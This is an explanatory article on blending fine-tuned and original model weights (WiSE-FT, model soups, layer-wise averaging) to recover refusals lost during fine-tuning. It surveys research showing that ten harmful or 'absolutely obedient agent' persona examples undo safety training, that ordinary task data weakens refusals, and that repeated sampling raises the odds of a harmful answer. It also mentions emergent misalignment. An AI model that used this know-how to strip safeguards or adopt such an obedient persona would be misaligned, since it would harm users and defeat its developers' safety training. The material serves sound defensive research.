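# Blending fine-tuned and original model weights to keep safety: interpolation, model averaging and their limits

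## How fine-tuning weakens safety, and what it means to blend weights

Weight interpolation combines two versions of a neural network by averaging their corresponding weights, the numbers the network learns in training. In AI safety, it is meant to address a side effect of fine-tuning. Companies train their language models to refuse harmful requests, but when other developers train those models further, for medicine, customer service or code, the refusals weaken, often unintentionally. The aim of averaging the fine-tuned model with the earlier version is to keep most of the new skill and most of the old refusals. The method is appealing largely because averaging needs no data and very little computing power.

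### Weights, training and fine-tuning

A language model takes text and computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). It does this through a long chain of multiplications and simple nonlinear steps, and the numbers it multiplies by are its weights. Even a small model has about a billion weights. The weights, listed in a fixed order, form a vector θ, and two models with the same architecture differ only in the entries of θ.

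Developers set a model's weights in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. The resulting pre-trained model can continue almost any document but has not been taught when to decline a request. In post-training, developers train the model on instructions paired with good responses (instruction tuning), and then train it to give responses that people prefer, often by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Post-training also includes safety training, which teaches the model to refuse requests for things like malware and fraud schemes. The result is the aligned starting model that downstream developers fine-tune.

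Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of task data. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write the new weights as the starting weights θ₀ plus an update Δ, and describe fine-tuning as the search for the Δ that minimises

Σᵢ −log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ₀ + Δ)

Here sᵢ is the system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation), uᵢ the user's message and aᵢ the response the developer wants. The sum is small when the model gives high probability to the wanted responses. It has no term for refusals, so the objective does not penalise a change to the weights that helps with the task data but also makes the model more likely to write malware.

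Training every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory, so many developers use low-rank adaptation (LoRA). They freeze the original weights and, for a weight matrix W, train two thin matrices, B and A, whose product BA they add to W. B and A together form an adapter, and the inner dimension they share is called the rank. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and the rank is 16, the adapter holds 131,072 numbers, less than one per cent of the roughly 16.8 million in W. The fine-tuned model uses W + BA in place of W, so BA (up to a fixed scaling factor) is that matrix's part of the update Δ, and any operation on an update can also be applied to an adapter.

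### Counting refusals

To find out whether an update has weakened refusals, researchers put a fixed list of harmful requests to the model and count how many it answers:

attack success rate = harmful requests answered ÷ harmful requests asked

Lower is safer. The word "attack" misleads a little, since in many of these tests nobody tries to trick the model; they simply ask.

How unsafe a fine-tuned model appears depends on how its responses are judged. The simplest method is to search each response for stock phrases of refusal, such as "I'm sorry", and count it as harmful if none appear. Other researchers use a classifier trained to spot harmful content, or ask a second language model to judge the response against written rules. These methods can disagree widely. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ordinary instruction data, keyword search flagged 44.6% of its responses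 to harmful requests, while a GPT-4 judge gave its worst score to 31.8%. Keyword search erred in both directions. It treated a set of smuggling instructions as safe because they contained the word "illegal", and it flagged a response that had been asked for an article linking vaccines to autism but reported that the evidence shows no link.

Judges built on language models can mistake meaningless replies for unsafe ones. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on multiple-choice questions and found that the models then answered safety questions with single letters. Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, marked many of these replies as unsafe. A rise in the attack success rate can therefore come from a model that has stopped making sense. Figures from different request lists or judges are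 also not directly comparable.

### Three kinds of fine-tuning data

Research on this problem more or less starts with Qi and colleagues. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, through OpenAI's paid interface, and Meta's openly available Llama-2-7b-Chat. They tested each model before and after fine-tuning on 330 harmful instructions, thirty for each of eleven categories drawn from the two companies' usage policies. GPT-4 scored every response from 1 to 5, and the "harmfulness rate" is the share of responses that scored 5. This is a strict form of attack success rate because partly helpful answers do not count.

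| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo: before → after | Llama-2-7b-Chat: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 openly harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 openly harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 identity-shifting examples | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 68.2% |
| Alpaca (ordinary instructions) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (ordinary instructions) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

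The "before" figures differ between rows because each dataset had its own system prompt, which Qi and colleagues used both before and after fine-tuning.

The openly harmful data paired harmful instructions with responses that carried them out. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten such pairs cost less than $0.20 and undid most of its safety training. For Llama, the ten-example run took five steps of gradient descent. The test instructions did not overlap with the training examples, so the model had not merely memorised them.

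No example in the identity-shifting data was overtly harmful. Some had the model declare itself an "absolutely obedient agent", and the rest had it follow innocent instructions, such as explaining gravity, after a fixed, eager opening phrase. Neither OpenAI's moderation tool nor the GPT-4 judge flagged any of them. The test prompts used the same persona and wording, which surely contributed to the effect. But the original models had a harmfulness rate of zero when given the same persona prompt, so the prompt alone does not explain it.

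Alpaca and Dolly are collections of everyday instructions with helpful responses. Fine-tuning on them does less damage, but that damage is more relevant to most developers. Qi and colleagues first removed the examples that touched on safety (1,902 of Alpaca's 52,000), to imitate a developer who takes no precautions. Training settings also made a large difference. Llama's rate after Alpaca rose from 16.1% to 46.4% when the learning rate was 5 × 10⁻⁵ instead of the recommended 2 × 10⁻⁵ and the batch size was 16 instead of 128. LoRA gave no protection in these experiments, leaving Llama at 25.2% after Alpaca, compared with 16.1% after full fine-tuning.

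Both models are old now, but work from 2026 finds the same effect in newer ones. In *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to fine-tune four more recent models on harmless data from up to five fields, and in 15 of 16 cases the fine-tuned model refused less than its starting model. Averaged over seven benchmarks, refusals fell by at most 5.6 percentage points after training on mathematics, but by 64.5 points when Llama-3.2-3B was trained on code. But *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a substantial loss of safety after LoRA training on grade-school mathematics problems, though less than harmful data causes. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that two 8-billion-parameter models became less safe in the early passes through the data, but were about as safe after five passes as at the start.

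In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), full fine-tuning on only 100 Alpaca examples raised the attack success rate of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 6.2% to 75.4%. The same run cut the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 68.6% to 55.0%, so few developers would ship the result. With LoRA, the attack success rate was 2.4% after 100 examples but 44.8% after 5,000. This increase with more examples may reconcile the paper's result with the earlier one, in which LoRA failed to protect a model fine-tuned on all of Alpaca.

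Guo and colleagues also found the damage easy to reverse. After the 100-example runs, ten safety examples brought the attack success rate back to 0%, which suggests that fine-tuning had overridden the model's tendency to refuse without erasing what underlies it. Adding safety data does not always work so well. When Qi and colleagues mixed safety examples into Alpaca for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the harmfulness rate fell from 31.8% to about 20% at best, still well above the original 5.5%. The data used in a model's original safety training would presumably work better, but companies rarely release it, though they often release the weights, which contain the results of that training.

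Whether blending can recover those results probably depends on the fine-tuning data. With ordinary task data, the loss of refusals is a side effect, so blending may restore them while keeping the task skill. If the data include harmful examples, as they may when a fine-tuning service accepts uploads from strangers, compliance with harmful requests is part of what the model learned and may be harder to separate from the task skill. Training on one narrow kind of harm can also make a model behave badly on unrelated questions, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. The identity-shifting experiment had earlier shown something similar but milder, when ten examples about a persona changed the model's responses to most of 330 unrelated requests.

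### The blend

Let θ₀ be the weights of the aligned starting model, θ₁ those of the fine-tuned model, and Δ = θ₁ − θ₀ the update. For a coefficient α between 0 and 1, the blend is

θ(α) = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁

Multiplying out gives θ₀ − αθ₀ + αθ₁, which is the same as

θ(α) = θ₀ + αΔ

In the first form, the blend is a weighted average, with α as the fine-tuned model's share. In the second, it is the starting model plus α times the change that fine-tuning made. Setting α = 0 gives the starting model, and α = 1 gives the fine-tuned model. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (Farn, Su and colleagues, 2024) uses this formula to restore refusals in language models. The same interpolation was already known in computer vision as WiSE-FT.

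Take a toy model with three weights. Before fine-tuning they are θ₀ = (2.0, −1.0, 0.5), and afterwards θ₁ = (3.0, −1.4, 0.5), so Δ = (1.0, −0.4, 0). With α = 0.25 the blend is

(2.0 + 0.25 × 1.0, −1.0 − 0.25 × 0.4, 0.5 + 0) = (2.25, −1.1, 0.5)

Taking the weighted average gives the same result. For the first weight, 0.75 × 2.0 + 0.25 × 3.0 = 2.25. Blending real models repeats this calculation for billions of weights and produces a single model that takes no more compute to run than either of the two models blended.

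The model's behaviour need not change in proportion to α, even though the weights do. Suppose a network multiplies its input by two weights in turn, and fine-tuning moves both from 1 to 3. An input of 1 gives an output of 1 before fine-tuning and 9 after. Halfway between, both weights are 2 and the output is 4, whereas the average of the two outputs is 5. In a deep network, such discrepancies could compound until the output is nonsense. They usually don't, which needs explaining. Because behaviour need not scale with α, halving the update does not guarantee halving the attack success rate.

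Blending requires both the original and the fine-tuned weights. Of the two models that Qi and colleagues studied, users could repair only Llama this way, because OpenAI let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo through its interface but did not give them the weights.

### The trade-off curve

Each choice of α gives a different blended model. A researcher can make several blends, say at α = 0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1, measure task performance and attack success rate for each, and plot one against the other to trace the trade-off curve. Farn and colleagues draw such curves for three models and four tasks, with the aligned starting model at one end and the fine-tuned model at the other.

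How well blending works depends more on the shape of the curve than on its ends. In an invented example, the starting model has 60% accuracy on the task and a 5% attack success rate, and the fine-tuned model has 80% and 45%. If both quantities changed in proportion to α, the curve would be a straight line, and the blend at α = 0.5 would have 70% accuracy and a 25% attack success rate. Each point of accuracy given up would lower the attack success rate by two points. If the halfway blend instead reached 77% and 12%, it would keep 17 of the 20 points of task gain and remove 33 of the 40 points of added risk. Blending is attractive when the curve bows like this, towards high accuracy and low attack success. A curve can also bow the other way, and then most blends lose the task skill long before they recover the refusals.

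Other methods with an adjustable setting also have a curve of attack success rate against task performance, so methods can be compared fairly by their curves. For a given model and task, one method beats another if it has a lower attack success rate at every level of task performance. Comparing methods at only one setting each is much less informative, because a worse method can look safer if it is set more cautiously.

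### Two meanings of "base"

Researchers often describe these methods as blending a fine-tuned model with the "base model", a term that has two meanings with opposite consequences for safety. Farn et al. and Seth et al. use it for the aligned starting model. Elsewhere it means the pre-trained model before any instruction tuning or safety training. Vishnubhotla et al. use it both ways in one paper.

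A model's raw and instruction-tuned versions can differ widely in safety, so it matters which one a fine-tuned model is blended with. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) scored the raw Llama-3.2-1B about 17 points below its instruction-tuned version on a set of safety benchmarks, and about 35 points below it on a set concerned with help for cyberattacks. Blending a fine-tuned model back towards the instruction-tuned version can restore refusals, which the raw version never had.

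Some researchers deliberately blend towards a less aligned model, for reasons other than safety. Post-training tends to make models overconfident, so Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, interpolate between raw and instruction-tuned models to make confidence match accuracy more closely. They report that toxicity rises as the blend approaches the raw model, and warn that refusals may suffer. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, blend a model from after RLHF with the instruction-tuned model from just before it. They use the same formula, (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ, but their θ₀ is the less aligned model. Lowering α recovers abilities such as translation that RLHF had eroded, but also lowers the reward that measures how well the model fits human preferences. A lower α therefore moves their weights away from the safety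 training, whereas it moves the weights towards that training when a developer is repairing a fine-tuned model.

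## Interpolating between a model before and after fine-tuning

Interpolation became a standard technique in computer vision for helping fine-tuned models keep their ability to recognise objects in unfamiliar kinds of pictures. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, called the method WiSE-FT, for "weight-space ensembles for fine-tuning". Later work on language models mostly uses the same method to preserve other properties.

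### What fine-tuning cost an image model

Wortsman and colleagues worked mainly with CLIP, an OpenAI image model with two parts, an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn pictures and captions into vectors. OpenAI trained both on captioned images from the web so that a picture and its own caption receive similar vectors. To classify a picture, a user writes one caption per class, such as "a photo of a lemon", and picks the caption whose vector best matches the picture's. This is called zero-shot classification because the model was not trained on that particular set of classes.

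Without further training, the largest CLIP model scores 76.6% on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Fine-tuning all its weights on ImageNet raises the score to 86.2%. Wortsman and colleagues also tested both versions on five collections that show ImageNet's classes under different conditions. ImageNet-V2 imitates the original test set with new photographs, ImageNet-R contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions, and ImageNet Sketch contains sketches. ObjectNet shows objects in varied scenes, and ImageNet-A contains natural photographs that an older network misclassified. Fine-tuning lowered the average accuracy on these five collections from 73.4% to 68.6%.

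The cause is similar to that of lost refusals. The training objective rewards correct labels on ImageNet photographs but has no term for sketches or sculptures, so nothing prevents training from making the model worse at recognizing them.

A developer can easily miss this damage. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller CLIP model for ten epochs at two learning rates, 3 × 10⁻⁵ and 3 × 10⁻⁶. The resulting models differed by 0.3 percentage points on ImageNet but by as much as 8 points on the shifted sets. Onda, Bailey and Farrell (2026), in *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning*, report something similar within a single training run. They fine-tuned a newer CLIP-type model on bird photographs, and its ability to match unfamiliar species to written descriptions peaked at around epoch 20. That ability had declined by epoch 60, when the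 model scored best on the training task.

### The two steps and the result

WiSE-FT begins with ordinary fine-tuning, which turns the weights θ₀ into θ₁. It then blends the two sets of weights at a chosen α, using the formula for θ(α) from the previous section, in a few lines of code. The original model must already be able to attempt the task, and it must have the same layers as the fine-tuned one. Wortsman and colleagues met both requirements by using the caption vectors as the starting weights of CLIP's final classification layer. Language models rarely need this preparation, since fine-tuning usually doesn't change the output layer's shape.

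They recommend α = 0.5 unless there is a particular reason to choose another value. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the largest CLIP model.

| Test set | Original (α = 0) | Fine-tuned (α = 1) | Blend (α = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.6 | 86.2 | 86.8 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 70.5 | 76.8 | 79.5 |
| ImageNet-R | 89.0 | 79.8 | 89.4 |
| ImageNet Sketch | 60.9 | 57.9 | 64.7 |
| ObjectNet | 69.1 | 63.3 | 71.1 |
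| ImageNet-A | 77.7 | 65.4 | 79.9 |
| Average of the five shifted sets | 73.4 | 68.6 | 76.9 |

The halfway blend was more accurate than both the original and fine-tuned models on all six test sets, including ImageNet, where fine-tuning had directly optimised accuracy. Of the other five sets, fine-tuning alone had improved accuracy on ImageNet-V2, the one most like the training data, and reduced it most on ImageNet-A.

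Other values of α show how strongly this trade-off curve bows. At α = 0.8, the blend scores 86.9% on ImageNet and 73.3% on the shifted sets, so removing a fifth of the update recovers 4.7 points on the shifted sets without lowering ImageNet accuracy. The shifted average peaks at 77.4% with α = 0.35, and ImageNet accuracy peaks at 87.1% with α = 0.6. A developer has to trade one for the other only between those two values, and moving from one to the other changes each score by just 1.4 points. Going outside that range improves neither score. The default of α = 0.5 works so well here because it lies within the range. For the two CLIP models with full results, tuning α improved the combined average by at most 0.4 points over the default.

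The default suits some other models less well. At α = 0.5, the ImageNet accuracy of a vision transformer that Google had pre-trained on its own labelled images fell from 85.4% to 82.9%. At α = 0.8, it lost only about 0.2 points and still gained 2.2 on the shifted sets. For BASIC-L, another model trained on images and text, the halfway blend raised shifted accuracy from the fine-tuned model's 76.3% to 83.4%, slightly below the original's 84.1%. In tests that trained only the final layer, the best α rose with the number of fine-tuning examples. With one example per class, the best blends were close to the original model.

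### Why the two models complement each other

The case where fine-tuning changes only the final layer is simple enough to work through. Let g(x) be the vector that the image encoder computes for picture x, and let W be the matrix of final-layer weights, so that the class scores are g(x)ᵀW. Blending the weights gives

g(x)ᵀ[(1 − α)W₀ + αW₁] = (1 − α)g(x)ᵀW₀ + αg(x)ᵀW₁

The right-hand side is a weighted average of the two models' scores. Suppose the picture is a sketch of a lemon. The original model gives "lemon" 9 and "tennis ball" 3, while the fine-tuned model gives them 4 and 6. At α = 0.5 the blend gives them 6.5 and 4.5, so it predicts "lemon". When the two models rank a pair of classes differently, an equal blend follows the model with the larger gap between its two scores.

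Wortsman and colleagues measured those gaps and found that the original model was more confident on the shifted sets and the fine-tuned model was more confident on ImageNet, so each tended to determine the blend's answer where it was more accurate. If refusals worked the same way, a blend would refuse whenever the original model was more confident in refusing than the fine-tuned model was in complying. The image experiments cannot test whether they do. The identity above also fails when fine-tuning changes every layer, so it cannot explain why averaging the weights still works in that case. Still, on all six test sets, the full blends did at least as well as choosing one of the two models at random for each picture.

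### Other ways of limiting the damage

Training more gently to avoid the damage worked no better than blending when Wortsman and colleagues tested it on the smaller CLIP model. They tried lowering the learning rate, shortening training, stopping early, and adding a penalty λ‖θ − θ₀‖² to the objective, which discourages the weights from moving far from their starting values. All of these gave points on or below the curve traced by varying α. Blending also takes less compute to tune, because trying another α requires only another evaluation, while trying another learning rate requires another training run.

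One rival did as well: a running average of the weights during training. The reason is that it can be a form of the same method. Let w_t be the weights after training step t, with w₀ = θ₀. The running average μ starts at θ₀ and follows

μ_t = βμ_{t−1} + (1 − β)w_t

where β is slightly less than 1. After T steps, the starting weights θ₀ still have a share of β^T in the average. The remaining 1 − β^T is spread over the weights from the training steps, with more on the later ones. The result is therefore a WiSE-FT blend with α = 1 − β^T, in which a weighted average of the training checkpoints takes the place of the final fine-tuned model. With β = 0.9999 and 10,000 steps, β^T is about 0.37 and α is about 0.63. When Wortsman and colleagues varied β, the results followed the WiSE-FT curve.

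Newer training methods match blending in some settings. For example, *Teaching Time Without Losing General Retrieval* (2026), a paper on video search, uses a "keep" loss during training to hold the model's outputs near those of the original. One training run with this loss matched the result of interpolating a model trained without it, without requiring a choice of α.

*A Tropical Geometry View of Forgetting* (2026) similarly compares WiSE-FT with methods that restrict the directions in which training may move the weights, using a small language model, OPT-1.3b. At equal forgetting, models trained with these methods learned slightly more than models produced with WiSE-FT, but the differences were not statistically significant over three training runs. A developer can also combine the two approaches by interpolating a model after restricted training.

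Wortsman and colleagues expected their findings to extend to language but tested only image classification. Image classifiers have no refusal behavior that fine-tuning could weaken, so the results apply to safety only by analogy. They also left open how to find the best α for a particular target.

### The alignment tax: the same formula in the other direction

Lin and colleagues blend a model from after RLHF with the one from just before it. They wanted to reduce the alignment tax, which is the loss of older abilities during preference training. This goal is the reverse of protecting refusals from task training.

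The researchers mainly used OpenLLaMA-3B. They first trained it on conversations to follow instructions, which gave θ₀, and then applied RLHF using a dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, which gave θ. Their main RLHF method was rejection sampling. In each round, the model generated 32 responses to each of 2,048 prompts, a reward model scored them, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on the best response to each prompt. They repeated some experiments with two other common methods, proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and direct preference optimisation (DPO).

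To measure the tax, they tested common-sense question answering, reading comprehension and translation from French to English. As RLHF went on and the reward rose, scores on reading comprehension and translation steadily declined. Common-sense scores improved at first and then declined as well.

Lin and colleagues compared averaging with early stopping, penalties on the distance from θ₀, LoRA, and distillation, which trains the new model to keep its outputs close to the old one's. They ran each method at several strengths and plotted reward against performance on the older abilities, so the comparison did not depend on one favourable setting. Averaging gave a better trade-off curve than nearly all the other methods. With PPO, it also beat the usual penalty on drifting from the starting model's outputs.

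Replaying old training data was a stronger competitor to averaging. OpenLLaMA's pre-training data are public, so the researchers could mix some of them into RLHF, with up to four times as much old data as new. Replay beat averaging on reading comprehension but lost on common sense and translation, even though averaging used no old data. Lin and colleagues suggest that the replayed sample was too small a part of the 1.2 trillion pre-training tokens to cover every ability.

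Lin and colleagues recommend α = 0.2, which they found reduced the alignment tax without lowering the reward. This blend keeps only a fifth of the RLHF update. A small part of the update may carry most of what RLHF taught, but it would be risky to conclude that a fifth of a model's safety training is enough. The reward combines helpfulness and harmlessness in one number, so a blend could become more helpful, refuse harmful requests less often, and still score the same. Lin and colleagues did not measure how often the blends refused such requests.

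### A separate share for each group of layers

A single α applies the same blend to every layer. To test whether this is sensible, Lin and colleagues divided OpenLLaMA's 26 layers into three consecutive groups and averaged one group at a time, keeping the RLHF weights in the other two. The results differed between groups, and averaging only the layers nearest the input improved both the reward and the older abilities for all three RLHF methods.

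They turned this into a method called Heterogeneous Model Averaging. It splits the model into K groups and gives group k its own share α_k:

θ⁽ᵏ⁾(blend) = (1 − α_k)θ₀⁽ᵏ⁾ + α_kθ⁽ᵏ⁾

The shares must average to a chosen α. With K = 3 and α = 0.2, for example, they could be 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Within this constraint, the method searches for the shares that give the highest reward. Fixing the average keeps the blend at roughly the same distance from θ₀, so the search cannot raise the reward simply by restoring the whole RLHF update.

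Searching for the best shares by reinforcement learning would take a lot of computation. Lin and colleagues instead had the RLHF-trained model write responses, selected about 2,000 from the 5,000 with the highest rewards, and adjusted the shares until the blend gave those responses a high probability. This trains only K numbers and leaves both sets of model weights unchanged.

The layer-wise blends gave better curves than plain averaging. With six or nine groups, the reward rose but reading comprehension fell, probably because the extra freedom let the search overfit to the reward. Lin and colleagues therefore use three groups.

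Lin and colleagues also tried the method on Zephyr-7B-β, a larger model that its developers had trained with DPO. GPT-4 compared responses from the original Zephyr and from the blend with those of a reference model. The blend won 9.32% of its comparisons and the original won 8.10%. Reading comprehension scores rose from 37.47 to 38.93 and translation scores from 36.55 to 37.23, while common sense scores barely changed. A second Zephyr model showed smaller gains in win rate. These figures compare the layer-wise blend with an unblended model, so they do not show how much using different shares for different layers contributed. The evidence for that comes from the curves, which are based on scores from reward and preference models.

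The search also needs a score to optimise, which for the alignment tax was the reward from preference training. A developer who wants to restore refusals would need a comparable score for safety, and the blend could overfit to it, as the nine-group version seems to have overfitted to the reward.

### Recovering variety in a reasoning model's answers

Blending can recover more than accuracy. Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, used it on models that write out their reasoning before answering. Users of such models often sample several answers and then take a majority vote or have another model choose the best one. It therefore matters whether at least one of k attempts is correct, a measure called Pass@k. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability ρ, then

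Pass@k = 1 − (1 − ρ)ᵏ

Two models can have the same average accuracy but very different Pass@k. For example, one model might solve each of two problems half the time, while another always solves the first and never solves the second. Both have an average Pass@1 of 50%. With four attempts per problem, the first model reaches about 94% and the second stays at 50%.

Fine-tuning pushes models towards the second pattern. When Dang and colleagues trained Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-2.5-0.5B on mathematics problems, Pass@1 kept rising, but Pass@k for larger k peaked early and then fell. The models' repeated attempts at a problem increasingly followed a single line of reasoning, correct or not.

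To remedy this, Dang and colleagues used a variant of WiSE-FT, averaging a later checkpoint equally with the one from the end of the first epoch instead of with the original model. The blends kept the early checkpoint's variety and matched or exceeded the later one's accuracy, and both measures kept improving as training continued. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the blend did 5–7% better than the final checkpoint when the researchers sampled many answers and selected one. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes a model's word choices more random, also increased variety, but it lowered average accuracy and never reached the blend's Pass@k.

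Dang and colleagues tested only mathematics and did not measure refusals. Varied answers may be less desirable when a model should refuse, because someone making a harmful request needs only one response that complies. If a model complies on 5% of independent attempts, the chance of at least one success in 32 attempts is 1 − 0.95³², or about 81%. A blend that restores varied answers might make repeated requests more effective even if its average attack success rate stays the same.

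### When the earlier model makes the blend worse

Some pairs of models blend poorly. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) counted the questions that a model answered correctly before a stage of training but incorrectly afterwards, correcting for lucky guesses. This count reveals losses that an average score can hide when a model forgets some facts and learns others. They then tried to reverse the losses by interpolating each of three 7-billion-parameter models with the checkpoint it was trained from.

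Adding even a small share of the earlier weights made Qwen2.5-Coder, a programming model, perform worse and OpenThinker3, a reasoning model, perform much worse. An earlier OpenThinker model improved slightly overall but still lost some of what it had known. Harmon and colleagues conclude that merging does not yet reliably reduce forgetting.

They suspect that the weights of these models had moved unusually far during training. This would fit Dang and colleagues' success, since two checkpoints from one fine-tuning run are probably closer together, but it remains a hypothesis. If it is right, blending should be more dependable after a short fine-tuning run on a modest dataset than after the large-scale training that produces a new specialist model. Harmon and colleagues did not test refusals either, so the failures they found concern knowledge and reasoning.

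### From general abilities to refusals

Among the studies that blend models from before and after post-training, Hu and colleagues came closer to measuring safety. On their toxicity test, blends did worse as they approached the raw model. Scores stayed stable across the blends on WMDP, a set of questions about hazardous knowledge, but a model can know how to make something dangerous and still decline to explain it. Neither test measures how often a model refuses harmful requests. They also report that no blend was less safe than the raw model, which is weak assurance because the raw model had never learned to refuse.

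Farn and colleagues did make that measurement, on blends of aligned starting models with versions fine-tuned for ordinary tasks.

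## Averaging several fine-tuned models

Developers usually fine-tune a model several times with different learning rates, batch sizes and training lengths, keep the version that does best on held-out data, and discard the rest. In *Model soups*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) proposed averaging the weights of these models instead. They called the result a model soup and the models in it ingredients. Soups were meant to improve accuracy, and it isn't obvious that they should help with refusals. WiSE-FT averages a fine-tuned model with the aligned starting model, but an ordinary soup contains only fine-tuned models, each of which may have lost some of its refusals.

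### Uniform and greedy soups

Suppose a developer fine-tunes the same starting weights θ₀ k times. This gives k models θ₁, ..., θ_k, with updates Δ₁, ..., Δ_k. A uniform soup gives every model an equal share:

θ(soup) = (θ₁ + ... + θ_k) / k = θ₀ + (Δ₁ + ... + Δ_k) / k

An ensemble, which runs all k models and averages their outputs, costs k times as much to run as the soup.

One bad training run can spoil a uniform soup, so Wortsman and colleagues mainly use a greedy soup, which tests each model before letting it in:

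1. Fine-tune k models from the same start with different settings.
2. Measure each model's accuracy on held-out validation data and sort the models from best to worst.
3. Put the best model in the soup.
4. Take the next model on the list, average it equally with the models already in the soup, and measure the accuracy of that average.
5. Keep the new model if accuracy has not fallen. Otherwise leave it out.
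6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until the list runs out.

A greedy soup's validation score starts at the best single model's score and never falls, so the soup does at least as well on the validation data as any of its candidates. This holds only for the score used to select the models. If that score is task accuracy, the selection does not screen out models that have stopped refusing harmful requests.

Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned a small CLIP model on ImageNet 72 times, each time with randomly chosen settings. The table gives accuracy in per cent on ImageNet and on the five shifted image collections used in the WiSE-FT experiments.

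| Method | ImageNet | Average of the five shifted sets |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 80.38 | 47.83 |
| Uniform soup | 79.97 | 51.45 |
| Greedy soup (5 models) | 81.03 | 50.75 |
| Ensemble | 81.19 | 50.77 |

The greedy soup nearly matched the ensemble and took a fraction of the compute to run. The uniform soup did slightly worse than the best single model on ImageNet because some of the 72 runs had produced poor models. For ALIGN, another model trained on images and text, all twelve fine-tuned versions were accurate, and even the uniform soup beat the best of them. The greedy soup, which averaged five of the versions, beat the best single ALIGN model by 0.5 points.

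The largest experiment used ViT-G, a vision transformer that Google had pre-trained on its own images. The greedy procedure kept 14 of 58 fine-tuned versions. The resulting soup scored 90.94% on ImageNet, a record at the time, compared with 90.72% for the version with the best validation score. On the shifted sets, the soup scored 85.02% and that version scored 84.38%. Gains were less reliable on text. With two older language models and four classification tasks, the greedy soup improved on the best single model in six of eight cases, by at most 1.4 points.

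Averaging fine-tuned models helped more when the models differed more. Wortsman and colleagues measured the angle between the weight updates of pairs of models fine-tuned from the same starting model. The wider the angle, the more the averaged model's accuracy exceeded the pair's average accuracy. Angles were wider when the models differed in learning rate or data augmentation as well as random seed.

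### What averaging leaves in place

If the benefit of a soup comes from the differences between its ingredients, it matters a good deal whether the damage to refusals is one of those differences. Take a toy model with three weights and suppose, for simplicity, that raising the first weight weakens refusals. The second and third weights each carry a task skill. Two fine-tuning runs give the updates

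Δ₁ = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and Δ₂ = (0.6, 0, 0.8)

and their average is

(0.6, 0.4, 0.4)

Averaging halved each skill, because only one of the two models had it, but left the harmful change the same size. The averaged model is closer to the starting model than either fine-tuned model is (its update has length 0.82 and theirs have length 1), but it is no closer in the direction that affects refusals.

The same holds for any number of models. Write each update as a shared part s plus a part of its own, dᵢ. The average update is then

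s + (d₁ + ... + d_k) / k

If the separate parts are equally long and at right angles to one another, their average is shorter than each part by a factor of √k. Averaging more models therefore shrinks the second term but leaves s unchanged.

The ingredients of a typical soup come from the same data. They share the task skill, which is why the soup keeps it, and if the data weaken refusals they probably share much of that damage too. Even models trained for different fields might share some of it. Seth and colleagues found weaker refusals in nearly all of their fine-tuned models, whichever field the data came from. But that is a similarity in behaviour. Two updates could weaken refusals by changing different weights, and in that case averaging would help more than the toy model suggests. It would also help if only one of k models had picked up a harmful component, since averaging divides that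 component by k. (The attack success rate need not fall by the same factor, for the reasons that apply to any blend.)

Adding the aligned starting model to the soup shrinks the shared part. With two fine-tuned models and the starting model in equal shares, the toy update becomes (0.4, 0.27, 0.27). This is the same as making the soup first and then interpolating it back towards the start with α = 2/3. But an equal share has little effect in a large soup. With ten fine-tuned models and one starting model, α is 10/11, so the harmful component shrinks by only 9%. A developer who wants to restore refusals should therefore set the starting model's share directly instead of giving every model an equal share.

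Greedy selection on task accuracy would probably leave out the starting model, which usually has the lowest accuracy of the candidates and would be added only if it didn't make the averaged model less accurate. The selection would need to include a refusal test. The added model also has to be the aligned one, because Hu and colleagues found that blending towards a raw model increases toxicity.

### Averaging within one training run

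Several other methods average weights, and they differ in how much of the starting model they retain.

| Method | What it averages | Share of the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| WiSE-FT | The starting model and one fine-tuned model | 1 − α |
| Model soup | Models from separate fine-tuning runs | None, unless added |
| Stochastic weight averaging | Checkpoints from late in one run | None |
| Exponential moving average | All checkpoints of one run, with more weight on later ones | β^T after T steps |
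| Rewarded soup | Models trained on different rewards | None, unless added |

Stochastic weight averaging is unlikely to restore refusals, because the late checkpoints it averages come from one run and share most of their update. Any effect the run had on refusals early on is therefore present in all of them.

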